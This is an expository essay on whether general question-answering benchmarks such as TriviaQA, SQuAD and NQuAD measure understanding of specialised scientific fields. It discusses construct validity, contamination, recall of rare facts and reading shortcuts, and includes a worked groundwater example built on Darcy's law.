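# General question-answering benchmarks as tests of understanding in narrow scientific fields

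## What a question-answering benchmark measures and what understanding a field requires

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In a question-answering benchmark, each task, or item, is a question with a reference answer. The best-known sets are general benchmarks, which cover many subjects and are not designed for any one specialised field. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions, NewsQA of questions about news articles, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) of multiple-choice questions at school, college and professional level in 57 subjects.

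Developers announce new models with scores on general question-answering benchmarks, and buyers, journalists and regulators read the scores as summaries of what a model can do. That reading is doubtful for narrow work. A plasma physicist who wants help with a fusion experiment needs to know whether a model understands fusion, and a high score on questions from dozens of other subjects is at best indirect evidence of that. Critics of general benchmarks go further, arguing that the tests reward recalling stored facts or answers and so reveal little about understanding of any specialised science. Judging this criticism requires an account of how a benchmark turns an ability into a number and what it means to understand a field.

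### From an ability to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. The phenomenon is the ability the benchmark's makers want to measure, such as reasoning or knowledge of chemistry. Nobody can observe it directly, so the makers choose a task for models to perform and a metric for marking the results. The claim is what they conclude about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer.

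If a benchmark has N items and the metric gives item i a mark sᵢ between 0 and 1, the score is usually the plain average, (s₁ + … + s_N)/N. It is harder to establish what each mark reflects and what the average is evidence of. Solving a GSM8K problem takes reading comprehension, reasoning and correct arithmetic, so a wrong answer may come from a failure in any of them. A model may also reason well but lose the mark because of the form of its answer. Logical reasoning in general involves much more than school word problems contain, which is why Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a generally valid test of school mathematics but are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

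Researchers nonetheless often report a score as though it were the ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark, because the ability decides whether it can price insurance or teach children.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability that people take it to measure. The term comes from psychology. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) applied it to tests of postulated attributes, such as proneness to anxiety, for which no single criterion would settle how much of the attribute a person has. Domain understanding is also such an attribute. It cannot be measured directly, so experts infer it from many performances.

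Content validity, one of several kinds of evidence about construct validity, concerns coverage. The tester defines the universe of items that matter and samples from it systematically. Bean and colleagues give an example of a poor sample using the AIME, an American mathematics contest that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark made of them would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

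A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability. If two tests both measure understanding of nuclear physics, they should rank the same models similarly. Discriminant validity requires that tests of different abilities agree less.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts later performance on the work that matters. A test can have predictive validity even if its items look nothing like that work. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) identifies the outcome to predict as performance in real-world deployment.

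In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick (1995) argued that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a test score, not of the test itself. A model's score on undergraduate physics questions may be good evidence that it knows the syllabus but poor evidence that it could diagnose a fault in a reactor. Messick described two general ways such a conclusion can fail. The test may leave out important parts of the ability, or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the ability. One example of the second problem is a question that can be answered correctly without the ability, because its wording or format contains clues, called shortcuts, or because the respondent already knows the material well. For language models, the familiar material can include the test itself, since its questions or close copies of them may be in the training data, a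 problem researchers call contamination.

Convergent and discriminant evidence raises doubts about what current benchmarks measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of problems with answer formats. For every pair of the remaining 48, they measured how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within either group agreed with each other. In an analysis of individual answers, a single underlying ability also predicted how models answered a knowledge set and a reasoning set about as well as two separate abilities did. Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of unsafe requests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement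 about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

A question set that its makers present as a test of scientific reasoning may rank models much as a test of stored knowledge would. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which raises a model's scores on nearly everything, and Kearns found that the dominant ability researchers extract from benchmark scores tends to be a proxy for model size. This pattern undermines the claim that any one general benchmark isolates understanding, but a common factor that raises all scores might also raise performance in a narrow field.

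### The argument against general scores

Criticism of general benchmarks predates its application to narrow scientific fields. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the literature on AI evaluation, quotes an earlier critique that called presenting a benchmark as general-purpose "ultimately dangerous and deceptive". In *Nuclear QA* (2023), Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, applied the criticism to narrow science. They argued that existing benchmarks mostly draw on ready-made material such as trivia shows, school and college texts and online news, that benchmark makers favour broad topics over important sub-fields, and that many of the questions require no proper understanding of the subject. For these reasons, they wrote NuclearQA, a set of questions for the nuclear domain.

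Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. General benchmarks take their items largely from trivia, news and examinations.
2. A model can answer many items of these kinds by recall or by shortcuts.
3. If a model can earn a score by recall or shortcuts, that score is no evidence of domain understanding.
4. Therefore a high score on a general benchmark does not show that a model understands a specialised field.

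The premises about where items come from and how a model can answer them are empirical. Counting items would settle the first. The second depends on the item, the model and the training data, and the critics need to show that models do answer this way often enough to distort the score, not only that they can. Acharya and colleagues assert both premises but test neither, since they tested models only on their own nuclear questions. They do give one relevant example, NQuAD, an earlier nuclear question set in which each question comes from a passage that contains its answer, so a model that can read a short text can answer without knowing any nuclear science.

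There is independent evidence that shortcuts have inflated scores. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a benchmark of natural-language arguments by exploiting accidental correlations in the data. People taking such a test usually do not notice these correlations.

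It is too strong to say that a score earned by recall is no evidence of understanding. Pupils could have memorised the answers to many school examination questions, but examiners still learn something from the marks because recall and understanding tend to go together among pupils. If the same is true of models, a score built on recall is indirect evidence of understanding. Whether it is true is a question of predictive validity and needs data. Mitchell and Krakauer give a reason for doubt: an assessment that suits humans may not suit machines, which can reach the same answers in other ways.

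The conclusion is only that a general benchmark score is not enough to show whether a model understands a narrow field. The model may still understand it perfectly well.

### How makers build benchmarks in practice

Bean and colleagues reviewed articles on language-model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claims.

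Of the 445 benchmarks, 38.2% took items from human exams or other existing sources, and 43.3% had new items that their makers wrote by hand. Many mixed several sources. In their recommendations, the reviewers describe the 38.2% slightly differently, as reusing exams or earlier benchmarks. These figures do not refute the premise about sources, because it concerns general benchmarks, for which the review gives no separate figure. The review also counts each benchmark once, however many developers report it, while most public debate is about a few famous sets.

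The figures on scoring and justification support the critics more clearly. Exact matching was at least one of the metrics in 81.3% of the benchmarks and the only one in 40.7%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query in response to a plain-language request. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Leaving out these estimates and tests matters most for small benchmarks, and benchmarks for narrow fields tend to be small. On 100 items, a model that answers 70% correctly has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so its underlying rate could plausibly lie between 61% and 79%, and a five-point lead over another model may be due to chance.

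These shares are rough. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 of the papers and agreed on an average of 68.1% of the entries. They agreed on only 31.7% of the entries about how closely a task resembled real use, and on 53.7% of those about whether the makers had given evidence of validity. The search also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those published in specialist journals, where a test for nuclear engineering or fusion physics is most likely to appear.

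### What it means to understand a field

The argument depends just as much on what "understanding" means, and philosophy of science offers an account of it that a tester can turn into questions. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2003) tied understanding to the intelligibility of theories. They made intelligibility depend on context, so a theory can become intelligible, or stop being intelligible, as a science changes. Henk de Regt developed the idea in his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, where he argues that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. According to the book's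 reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, intelligibility varies between contexts chiefly because scientists' skills differ.

This criterion puts more weight on being able to use facts than on knowing them. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) applies it to machines and adds that the machine must use the consequences it recognises in a new context. Recall cannot meet this requirement, because a machine cannot have stored the answer to a truly new case.

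Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, with de Regt as one of the authors, worked the account into a scheme for testing. They treat understanding as an ability that comes in degrees. How well an agent understands a phenomenon depends on how complete a representation of it the agent has, on whether the agent can produce consistent and empirically adequate explanations, and on how broad a range of correct inferences the agent can draw about what would happen if things were different. A type of question goes with each:

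- What-questions, such as "What is the charge of the electron?", call for information. Retrieval is enough to answer them.
- Why-questions, such as "Why is charge conserved?", call for an explanation. Since a model may have memorised a standard explanation, Barman and colleagues recommend unusual contrasts (why this rather than that?) whose answers are hard to look up.
- What-if questions call for an inference about changed circumstances. The change may concern a quantity inside the model, as when someone asks how the period of a weight on a spring would alter with a stiffer spring, or something outside it, as when the spring breaks. To answer, the agent has to know where the explanation applies and where it stops.

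*A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) extends the scheme to technology and relies mainly on what-if questions, arguing that anyone who can answer them can also answer the others. Barman and colleagues had used all three types of question. An agent that can explain a phenomenon but cannot yet reason about changes to it has some understanding, which a test made only of what-if questions would miss.

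The scheme is a proposal and has no results yet. By November 2025, de Regt and his collaborators had begun work on whether such a benchmark is possible, according to the notes to his interview on the podcast Brain Inspired. The scheme does support a working definition of domain understanding as an agent's ability, in cases it has not seen before, to choose, apply and explain a field's models and to state the conditions under which they stop holding. This definition does not cover consciousness or inner mechanism. Barman and colleagues defend this omission by pointing to ordinary teaching, in which examiners judge students by what they can do, without inspecting their brains.

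### Understanding as reliable performance

A rival view does away with privileged types of question. For Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, to understand a subject is to answer well across the whole range of questions that make it up, and nothing further. They define a domain as a set of questions, a probability distribution over those questions, a set of possible answers that includes "I don't know", and a function S that gives each answer to a question a mark from 0 to 1. An answer with a mark of 0 is ridiculous. A system understands the domain if, for a question q that a tester draws at random from the distribution,

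- the expected value of S(q, answer) is at least a passing grade, for instance 0.7; and
- the probability that S(q, answer) = 0 is at most some negligible figure, for instance 0.001.

The condition on ridiculous answers matches how we ordinarily judge people. We would not say that someone understands physics if they averaged 90% in the subject but occasionally said that neutrons have an electric charge.

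It is also the expensive condition to check. If a tester draws n questions at random and meets no ridiculous answer, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. For a benchmark of 100 items that is 3%. Getting down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose to reduce the number by asking for explanations, since a sound explanation in effect answers many similar questions that nobody put. Here the rival view arrives, by way of statistics, at the why-questions that the philosophers recommend. (Their verdict that language models fell short outside very limited domains, such as capital cities, concerned the models of early 2024.)

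Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, define a similar notion called functional understanding, which a model has for a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. They consider the objection that a model might do this by using shortcuts or looking up answers in an enormous table. They reply that such a model must fail some possible test, because an accidental correlation does not hold in every case and a finite machine cannot store answers to an unlimited supply of questions.

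The reply is sound for an imaginary system that faces every possible test, but a real benchmark is a finite sample and can't reveal a shortcut that works throughout that sample. People who hold the rival view therefore have their own reason to distrust general scores. By their definition, a model understands nuclear engineering only if it does well on questions from the distribution that makes up the field, and a general benchmark draws few of its items from that distribution. Both they and the philosophers of science would grant that a model understood a field if it handled a large, fresh and well-chosen sample of the field's questions, including why- and what-if questions. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness would not, and no benchmark could settle that disagreement.

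### One law, five questions

Darcy's law, the basic equation of groundwater flow, illustrates how much a benchmark's choice of questions affects what it measures. Henry Darcy published the law in 1856 after experiments with water and columns of sand. In modern notation, it is q = K × i, where q is the volume of water crossing a unit of area per unit of time, K is the hydraulic conductivity of the ground, and i is the hydraulic gradient, the fall in hydraulic head per metre travelled. Head is the level to which water would rise in a narrow pipe open at a given point, and it combines the water's pressure with its elevation. Water moves only through the pores, so its average speed, v = K × i/n, is higher than q. Here n is the porosity, the share of the volume that consists of connected pores.

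| Item | Question | Reference answer | Can recall alone answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the law | What is Darcy's law? | Flow per unit area equals conductivity times hydraulic gradient | Yes |
| Compute a flow | A sand has conductivity 10⁻⁴ m/s and porosity 0.25, and the gradient is 0.01. How far does the water travel in a day? | About 0.35 m | Yes, with arithmetic |
| Find the limit | Why does the law fail in a flooded cave conduit? | Flow there is turbulent and no longer proportional to the gradient | Often |
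| Reject a false premise | In an aquifer where the water is still, pressure is higher 10 m below the water table than at the table. How fast does this difference drive water upward? | It drives no flow: differences in head move water, and head is the same at both depths | If the misconception is well known |
| Explain a reading | Dye released into the sand of the computation reaches a well 100 m away in 20 days. Why so soon? | Most likely a path of coarser material, with reasons for rejecting the alternatives | No, while the case is new |

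Any textbook contains the answer to a question that asks for Darcy's law. Asking how far groundwater travels in a day adds arithmetic. With a hydraulic conductivity of 10⁻⁴ m/s, a gradient of 0.01 and a porosity of 0.25, the water moves at 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 / 0.25 = 4 × 10⁻⁶ m/s, or about 0.35 m per day. A model that leaves out the porosity gets 0.09 m, so the question does detect one confusion, but a model can pass by applying a memorized formula. That is harder when the question asks what happens if the porosity halves while conductivity and gradient stay the same. The water then moves twice as fast but the volume delivered does not change, and a model has to distinguish speed from volume to get both right.

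The cave item concerns the limits of Darcy's law. Hydrologists judge these by the Reynolds number, which is speed times a characteristic length divided by the water's kinematic viscosity (about 10⁻⁶ m²/s). The law holds up to a Reynolds number somewhere between 1 and 10. For the sand in the table, with grains half a millimetre across, the number is about 0.0005. In a conduit one metre wide with water moving at 0.1 m/s, it is about 100,000, far above that limit. This is a standard topic, so a model may have memorized the explanation. Asking for a consequence is a stronger test. For example, if a storm quadruples the gradient, flow through the sand quadruples, but flow through the full conduit only roughly doubles, because turbulent flow grows with the square root of the gradient.

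The false premise works by prompting the model to calculate a number. Ten metres down, the pressure is higher by the weight of ten metres of water, but the elevation is ten metres lower, so the hydraulic head is the same and the water doesn't flow. Textbooks warn against confusing pressure with head, and a model that has learned this warning can repeat it. It has no memorised warning to rely on when the error is built into the data for a particular site.

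Explaining the dye reading requires most of what the working definition contains. At 0.35 m a day the dye should take about 290 days, so it has travelled roughly 14 times too fast. A steeper gradient could account for that only if it were about 0.14, which would be obvious from water levels in nearby wells. A lower porosity could account for it only if it were about 0.017, which is implausible for sand. The conductivity needed is about 1.4 × 10⁻³ m/s, which is ordinary for coarse sand or gravel. A buried channel of coarser material is therefore the leading explanation, and a second, slower arrival of dye many months later would support it. Exact matching cannot mark such an answer, so a marker needs a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, that gives credit for the alternatives considered, the numbers that exclude them and the further measurement proposed. The item also stops being a reliable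 test of understanding once the site's data and their explanation are published and enter a training set, because a model can then answer it from memory, as it can the first item.

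## Trivia and news questions

Almost every item in a trivia or news set is like the one that asks what Darcy's law is, in that someone has already written down the answer and a model only has to recall it or find it in a text. SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA and Natural Questions, all large sets published between 2016 and 2019, established this kind of test. Acharya and colleagues list all but Natural Questions among the general benchmarks they contrast with their own nuclear set.

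### Where the questions come from

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took paragraphs from 536 heavily linked Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions about each. The workers had to highlight the answer in the text, so every answer is a span, an unbroken run of words from the passage. For *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) used 12,744 CNN articles. They showed the question writers only the headline and summary points, to discourage questions that just reword a sentence. Other workers then read the full article and marked the answer, or recorded that there was none.

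*TriviaQA* and *SearchQA* started with existing quiz questions and added text to them afterwards. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collected 95,956 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then searched the web and Wikipedia for documents containing the answers. *SearchQA* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, 2017) took 140,461 clues from the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* and attached about 50 Google search snippets to each. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) instead used real queries typed into Google. For each query, annotators looked at a Wikipedia page from the search results and marked the passage that answered it and, where possible, a short answer within that passage.

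| Set | Sample item | Answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | What causes precipitation to fall? | gravity | Supplied Wikipedia paragraph |
| NewsQA | When were the findings published? | Thursday | Supplied CNN article |
| TriviaQA | What is solid CO2 commonly called? | dry ice | Memory, or documents from a search |
| SearchQA | This "Father of Our Country" didn't really chop down a cherry tree | George Washington | Memory, or search snippets |
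| Natural Questions | what color was john wilkes booth's hair | jet-black | Memory, or a supplied Wikipedia page |

(The *Jeopardy!* clue appears in *Ask the Right Questions* (2017), which describes a system trained on SearchQA.)

A SQuAD or NewsQA question usually makes sense only with its passage. For example, a question about when "the findings" were published can't be answered without the article. Quiz questions and search queries can stand alone, so researchers use them in both open-book tests, where the model is given documents or searches for them, and closed-book tests, where it gets only the question and has to recall the answer, usually a name.

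These benchmarks select for questions with short, checkable answers. One query in Natural Questions asks why Queen Elizabeth signed her name "Elizabeth R". The annotator found a paragraph explaining that the R stands for Regina, but marked no short answer. The version used for closed-book tests omits this question because it keeps only those with short answers of fewer than six tokens (words or pieces of words). SearchQA has no answer longer than three words, and about 93% of the answers in a sample from TriviaQA were titles of Wikipedia articles. The remaining questions are almost all what-questions, which Barman and colleagues classify as the type for which retrieval is enough.

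Quiz questions can be easier than they look. One TriviaQA question is about who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. As Joshi and colleagues point out, anyone who knows that Brigham Young founded Salt Lake City can answer it without the other two clues.

### Answering from memory

Makers of these datasets split them into training questions, which a model may learn from, and test questions, which it should not have seen. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked how many of the test questions were really new. A program searched for test answers that were also answers to training questions, and three experts compared 1,000 test questions from each dataset with training questions that had similar answers. In TriviaQA, 71.7% of the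 test answers had occurred in training and 33.6% of the test questions were repeats, compared with 63.6% and 32.5% in Natural Questions. Most repeats differed from the training question by only a word or two. For example, TriviaQA has a question about what a hygrometer measures in both its training and test sets.

Lewis and colleagues then broke down the scores of several systems on Natural Questions. The figures are percentages of exact matches:

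| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, which searches Wikipedia | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5 with 11 billion parameters, from memory | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

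The program in the last row only looks up an old question, yet it slightly outscored BART, a language model. Repeated questions contributed about 25 of T5's 36.6 points (0.325 × 77.2). Part of the fall across the columns occurs because questions with new answers tend to concern less familiar things and would be harder anyway. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are likely to appear in training.

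Overlap between the training and test halves of a quiz set matters less now, because developers no longer train a chatbot on the training half before testing it. But chatbots are trained on much of the web, where quiz questions and their answers are easy to find, so contamination has replaced that overlap as a problem.

Even without repeats, recall depends on how often a fact occurs in the training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and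 more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The count is rough, because in a hand check of 300 such documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

Kandpal and colleagues found two reasons to reject the explanation that models do worse on questions about rare facts simply because those questions are harder. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had had few, since the model had done poorly on them from the start. The retraining is the better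 evidence because it changes the documents while keeping the questions the same.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result with a different method in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They generated about 14,000 questions from a database of facts and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of GPT-3, then one of the strongest models, scored 19%. Larger models scored higher mainly on questions about popular subjects. Some correct answers were probably guesses, because a person's name often suggests a nationality and "red" is a reasonable guess at a colour.

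### Facts from a small literature

According to Kandpal and colleagues, TriviaQA questions are often about facts that occur in 100 to 100,000 training documents. Many facts that a specialist needs are much rarer. The creep behaviour of one weld in one steel may appear in a handful of reports, some of which may never have been on the public web. A model whose recall followed BLOOM's curve would score above 55% on a quiz about facts found in 10,000 training documents, but 25% on a quiz about facts found in ten.

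Training text can be scarce in narrow fields such as nuclear science. *NukeBERT* (Jain, Meenachi and Venkatraman, 2020) used 7,000 reports, theses and papers held by the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research in India to train a model on nuclear writing. Many were old, and some existed only as scans. After cleaning, the collection had about eight million words, compared with the 3.3 billion Google used to train BERT. BERT's vocabulary lacked more than half of the collection's roughly 30,000 most important terms, so it split "boron" into "bo" and "ron".

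Some knowledge in a small field is widely published. Darcy's law and the number of neutrons in an atom of uranium-238 appear in many textbooks, so a model can learn them from general sources. The rare-fact studies also tested only links between named things, such as a poet and a city, and Kandpal and colleagues left open whether the pattern holds for other tasks. A recall test would understate a model's understanding if the model knew few of a field's rare measurements but could still reason well from its well-known laws.

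### Recall in current models

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the trend in BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The estimate would work as a forecast only if developers changed nothing but model size, and they have changed many other things.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, is a test of recall built to be hard for strong models. It contains 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI's models of the time had got wrong at least once. GPT-4o, then the company's main model, answered 38% correctly without a search tool. Google DeepMind later published SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question version with duplicates and doubtful answers removed. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on this version, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

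SimpleQA also separates wrong answers from refusals to answer, which older quiz sets do not. OpenAI's September 2025 article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's small models on the set. The older one, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions and wrong on 75%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and declined to answer the other 52%. The two are almost equal in accuracy, but an engineer asking about a reactor would be much safer with the model that declines to answer more often and is wrong less often. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition of understanding would also separate them, provided the wrong answers were bad enough to count as ridiculous.

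Models may improve more slowly on specialised facts than on SimpleQA. Its questions are obscure, but they cover general subjects and have answers that the question writers could confirm on the public web. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of earlier work, concludes that larger models have raised average performance, while failures on rare and domain-specific knowledge persist and remain poorly characterised. SimpleQA scores also do not establish how models would rank in a field such as chemistry, where performance depends on more than recall.

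### Finding words in a passage

Supplying a passage removes most of the need for recall, but it creates other shortcuts. A model might guess the answer from the question alone or pick out whatever in the passage looks like an answer. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested for both by making two corrupted versions of each of five reading benchmarks. In one, they assigned a random question to every passage. In the other, they kept the questions but made the passages useless, and where the answer had to come from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among random words.

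Kaushik and Lipton found that models could answer many questions on some benchmarks without seeing both the question and the passage. On a test made from children's books, a model that saw only the question filled in missing verbs more accurately than one that also saw the story (55.7% against 52.5%). On Who-did-What, a set built from news articles, a model without the real question scored 52.2%, compared with 67.0% for the full task. On SQuAD, a model with both question and passage reached an F1 score of 79.1, where F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference answer. It scored only 4.0 with the question alone and 14.8 with the passage alone. Scores also fell sharply on a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about CNN articles when either part was missing. Kaushik and Lipton did not test NewsQA, TriviaQA or SearchQA, so their results don't show whether models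 can answer those questions from partial input.

SearchQA has a related weakness. Dunn and colleagues tested a program that ignored the question and chose the word most distinctive of the snippets, meaning a word common there and rare elsewhere. For questions with one-word answers, this word was correct 12.7% of the time, and the correct answer was among the top five such words 49.0% of the time. The snippets were Google search results for the question, so their selection already gave away much of the answer.

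A model can need both the question and the passage yet understand little of either if it only looks for a sentence that resembles the question. Trischler and colleagues sorted 1,000 questions from each of NewsQA and SQuAD by the reasoning they required. In SQuAD, 39.8% required only word matching, and another 34.3% required only recognizing a paraphrase in a single sentence. NewsQA's more careful design lowered these shares to 32.7% and 27.0%, which together still make up well over half of the sample.

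Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, showed how heavily the models of the time relied on such matching. They added a sentence to the end of a SQuAD passage that resembled the question but did not answer it. Their program built the sentence in steps:

1. It altered the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites and swapping names and numbers for similar ones.
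2. It chose a false answer of the same type as the true one.
3. It combined the altered question and the false answer into a statement.

Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. One passage describes Nikola Tesla's move to Prague in January 1880, and the question is what city he moved to that year. In the added sentence, Tadakatsu moves to Chicago in 1881. A careful reader ignores this sentence because it is about a different man and year.

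When Jia and Liang added whichever sentence lowered a model's score most, the average F1 score of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the added sentence was instead chosen at random, which allows a fairer comparison with people, the models averaged about 47, while people's average fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. Since the altered passages remained easy for people, most of the models' loss was due to how they processed the text.

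These figures are out of date. The systems of 2017 had learned the task chiefly from SQuAD's own training questions, whereas BERT and its successors first learned from billions of words of general text. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) recounts that SQuAD's makers responded to the criticism with a second version, which included questions that the passage does not answer. In 2019, Kwiatkowski and colleagues wrote that systems outperformed humans on SQuAD, and they argued that a model could spot its deliberately unanswerable questions with little reasoning. Jia and Liang's results do not show that a current chatbot would answer "Chicago" to the question about Tesla. The weakness of the questions is more lasting, because if a question's wording points to a single sentence, a correct answer cannot show that the model understood anything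 beyond that sentence, however capable the model is.

### A nuclear passage with the same fault

Using specialised passages while keeping the same question format may do little to help. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers write multiple-choice questions about passages from seven kinds of source. They found that neither the source nor the readability of a passage significantly affected how difficult its questions were. However, technical passages more often led to questions that needed logical reasoning, so the choice of passage can change the type of question.

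Jain and colleagues built NQuAD, the nuclear reading set released with their model NukeBERT, by giving nuclear researchers paragraphs from the Indian centre's papers and asking for questions in the researchers' own words. As in SQuAD, the answer had to lie within the paragraph. The set has 612 questions on 181 paragraphs, though their abstract reports more than 700 questions. According to one paragraph, cerium and tellurium are among the products that form in significant amounts as nuclear fuel burns up. The question is what forms in significant amounts during burn-up, and the answer is "Cerium and tellurium".

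A reader who had never heard of either element could answer, and the question would be just as easy if the elements had invented names. The same paragraph says that tellurium is corrosive, can exist in several chemical states in irradiated fuel, and can make the cladding around the fuel brittle. Someone testing understanding might ask which of those states threatens the cladding and what conditions favour it. NQuAD's format excludes that question because the paragraph does not contain the answer. The format also leaves little room for calculations, since it asks for phrases from the text, and Jain and colleagues stripped mathematical formulas from the text they prepared for training.

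The scores fit this diagnosis. Jain and colleagues trained ordinary BERT on SQuAD, without any nuclear training, and it reached an F1 score of 92.66 on NQuAD. NukeBERT, which was trained on the eight million words of nuclear text, SQuAD and NQuAD's own training questions, scored 93.87. Its lead was larger on exact matches, 88.31% against 83.11%, but the test had only about 76 questions, so this was a lead of about four questions. Some of the lead may also reflect practice on NQuAD's style of question rather than nuclear knowledge.

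BERT scored 92.66 on NQuAD with no nuclear training, which supports the objection that Acharya and colleagues raised to the benchmark. NQuAD is not necessarily a bad test of reading, since the score may well show that BERT could read nuclear prose, a useful ability in a program that searches a laboratory's reports. But as a measure of nuclear understanding, NQuAD leaves almost no room for a model with some understanding to score higher than a model with none.

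### Recall and reading in expert work

Defenders of these tests can reply that experts routinely recall facts and look things up. In the groundwater example, nobody could have attributed the dye reading to a channel of coarse material without knowing roughly how conductive sand and gravel are. Barman and colleagues likewise count information as part of understanding. A model that recalls nothing about fusion does not understand fusion, so a very low score on a fair recall test of the field is informative even if a high one is not.

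Finding evidence in papers is also part of scientific work, and it can compensate for weak recall. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, the models no longer did worse on rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found that a model with 2.7 billion parameters and a search tool beat the far larger GPT-3 on questions about the least popular subjects. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% correctly, against 38% for GPT-4o from memory. Closed-book scores are therefore a poor guide to what a model can look up. However, Mallen and colleagues also found that retrieved text sometimes misled large models on questions about popular subjects that they would otherwise have answered correctly, and search engines can't find a report that exists only in a laboratory's archive.

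A researcher has to decide what to search for, judge which papers are relevant, and read tables and methods as well as sentences. The makers of a SQuAD-style item have already done most of this work. They have chosen the document, selected the right paragraph and, except in the later version of SQuAD, guaranteed that the answer is there. Some newer sets include more of this work. Acharya and colleagues mention QASA, which has about 1,800 questions that test reasoning on scientific articles, though all the articles are about AI and machine learning.

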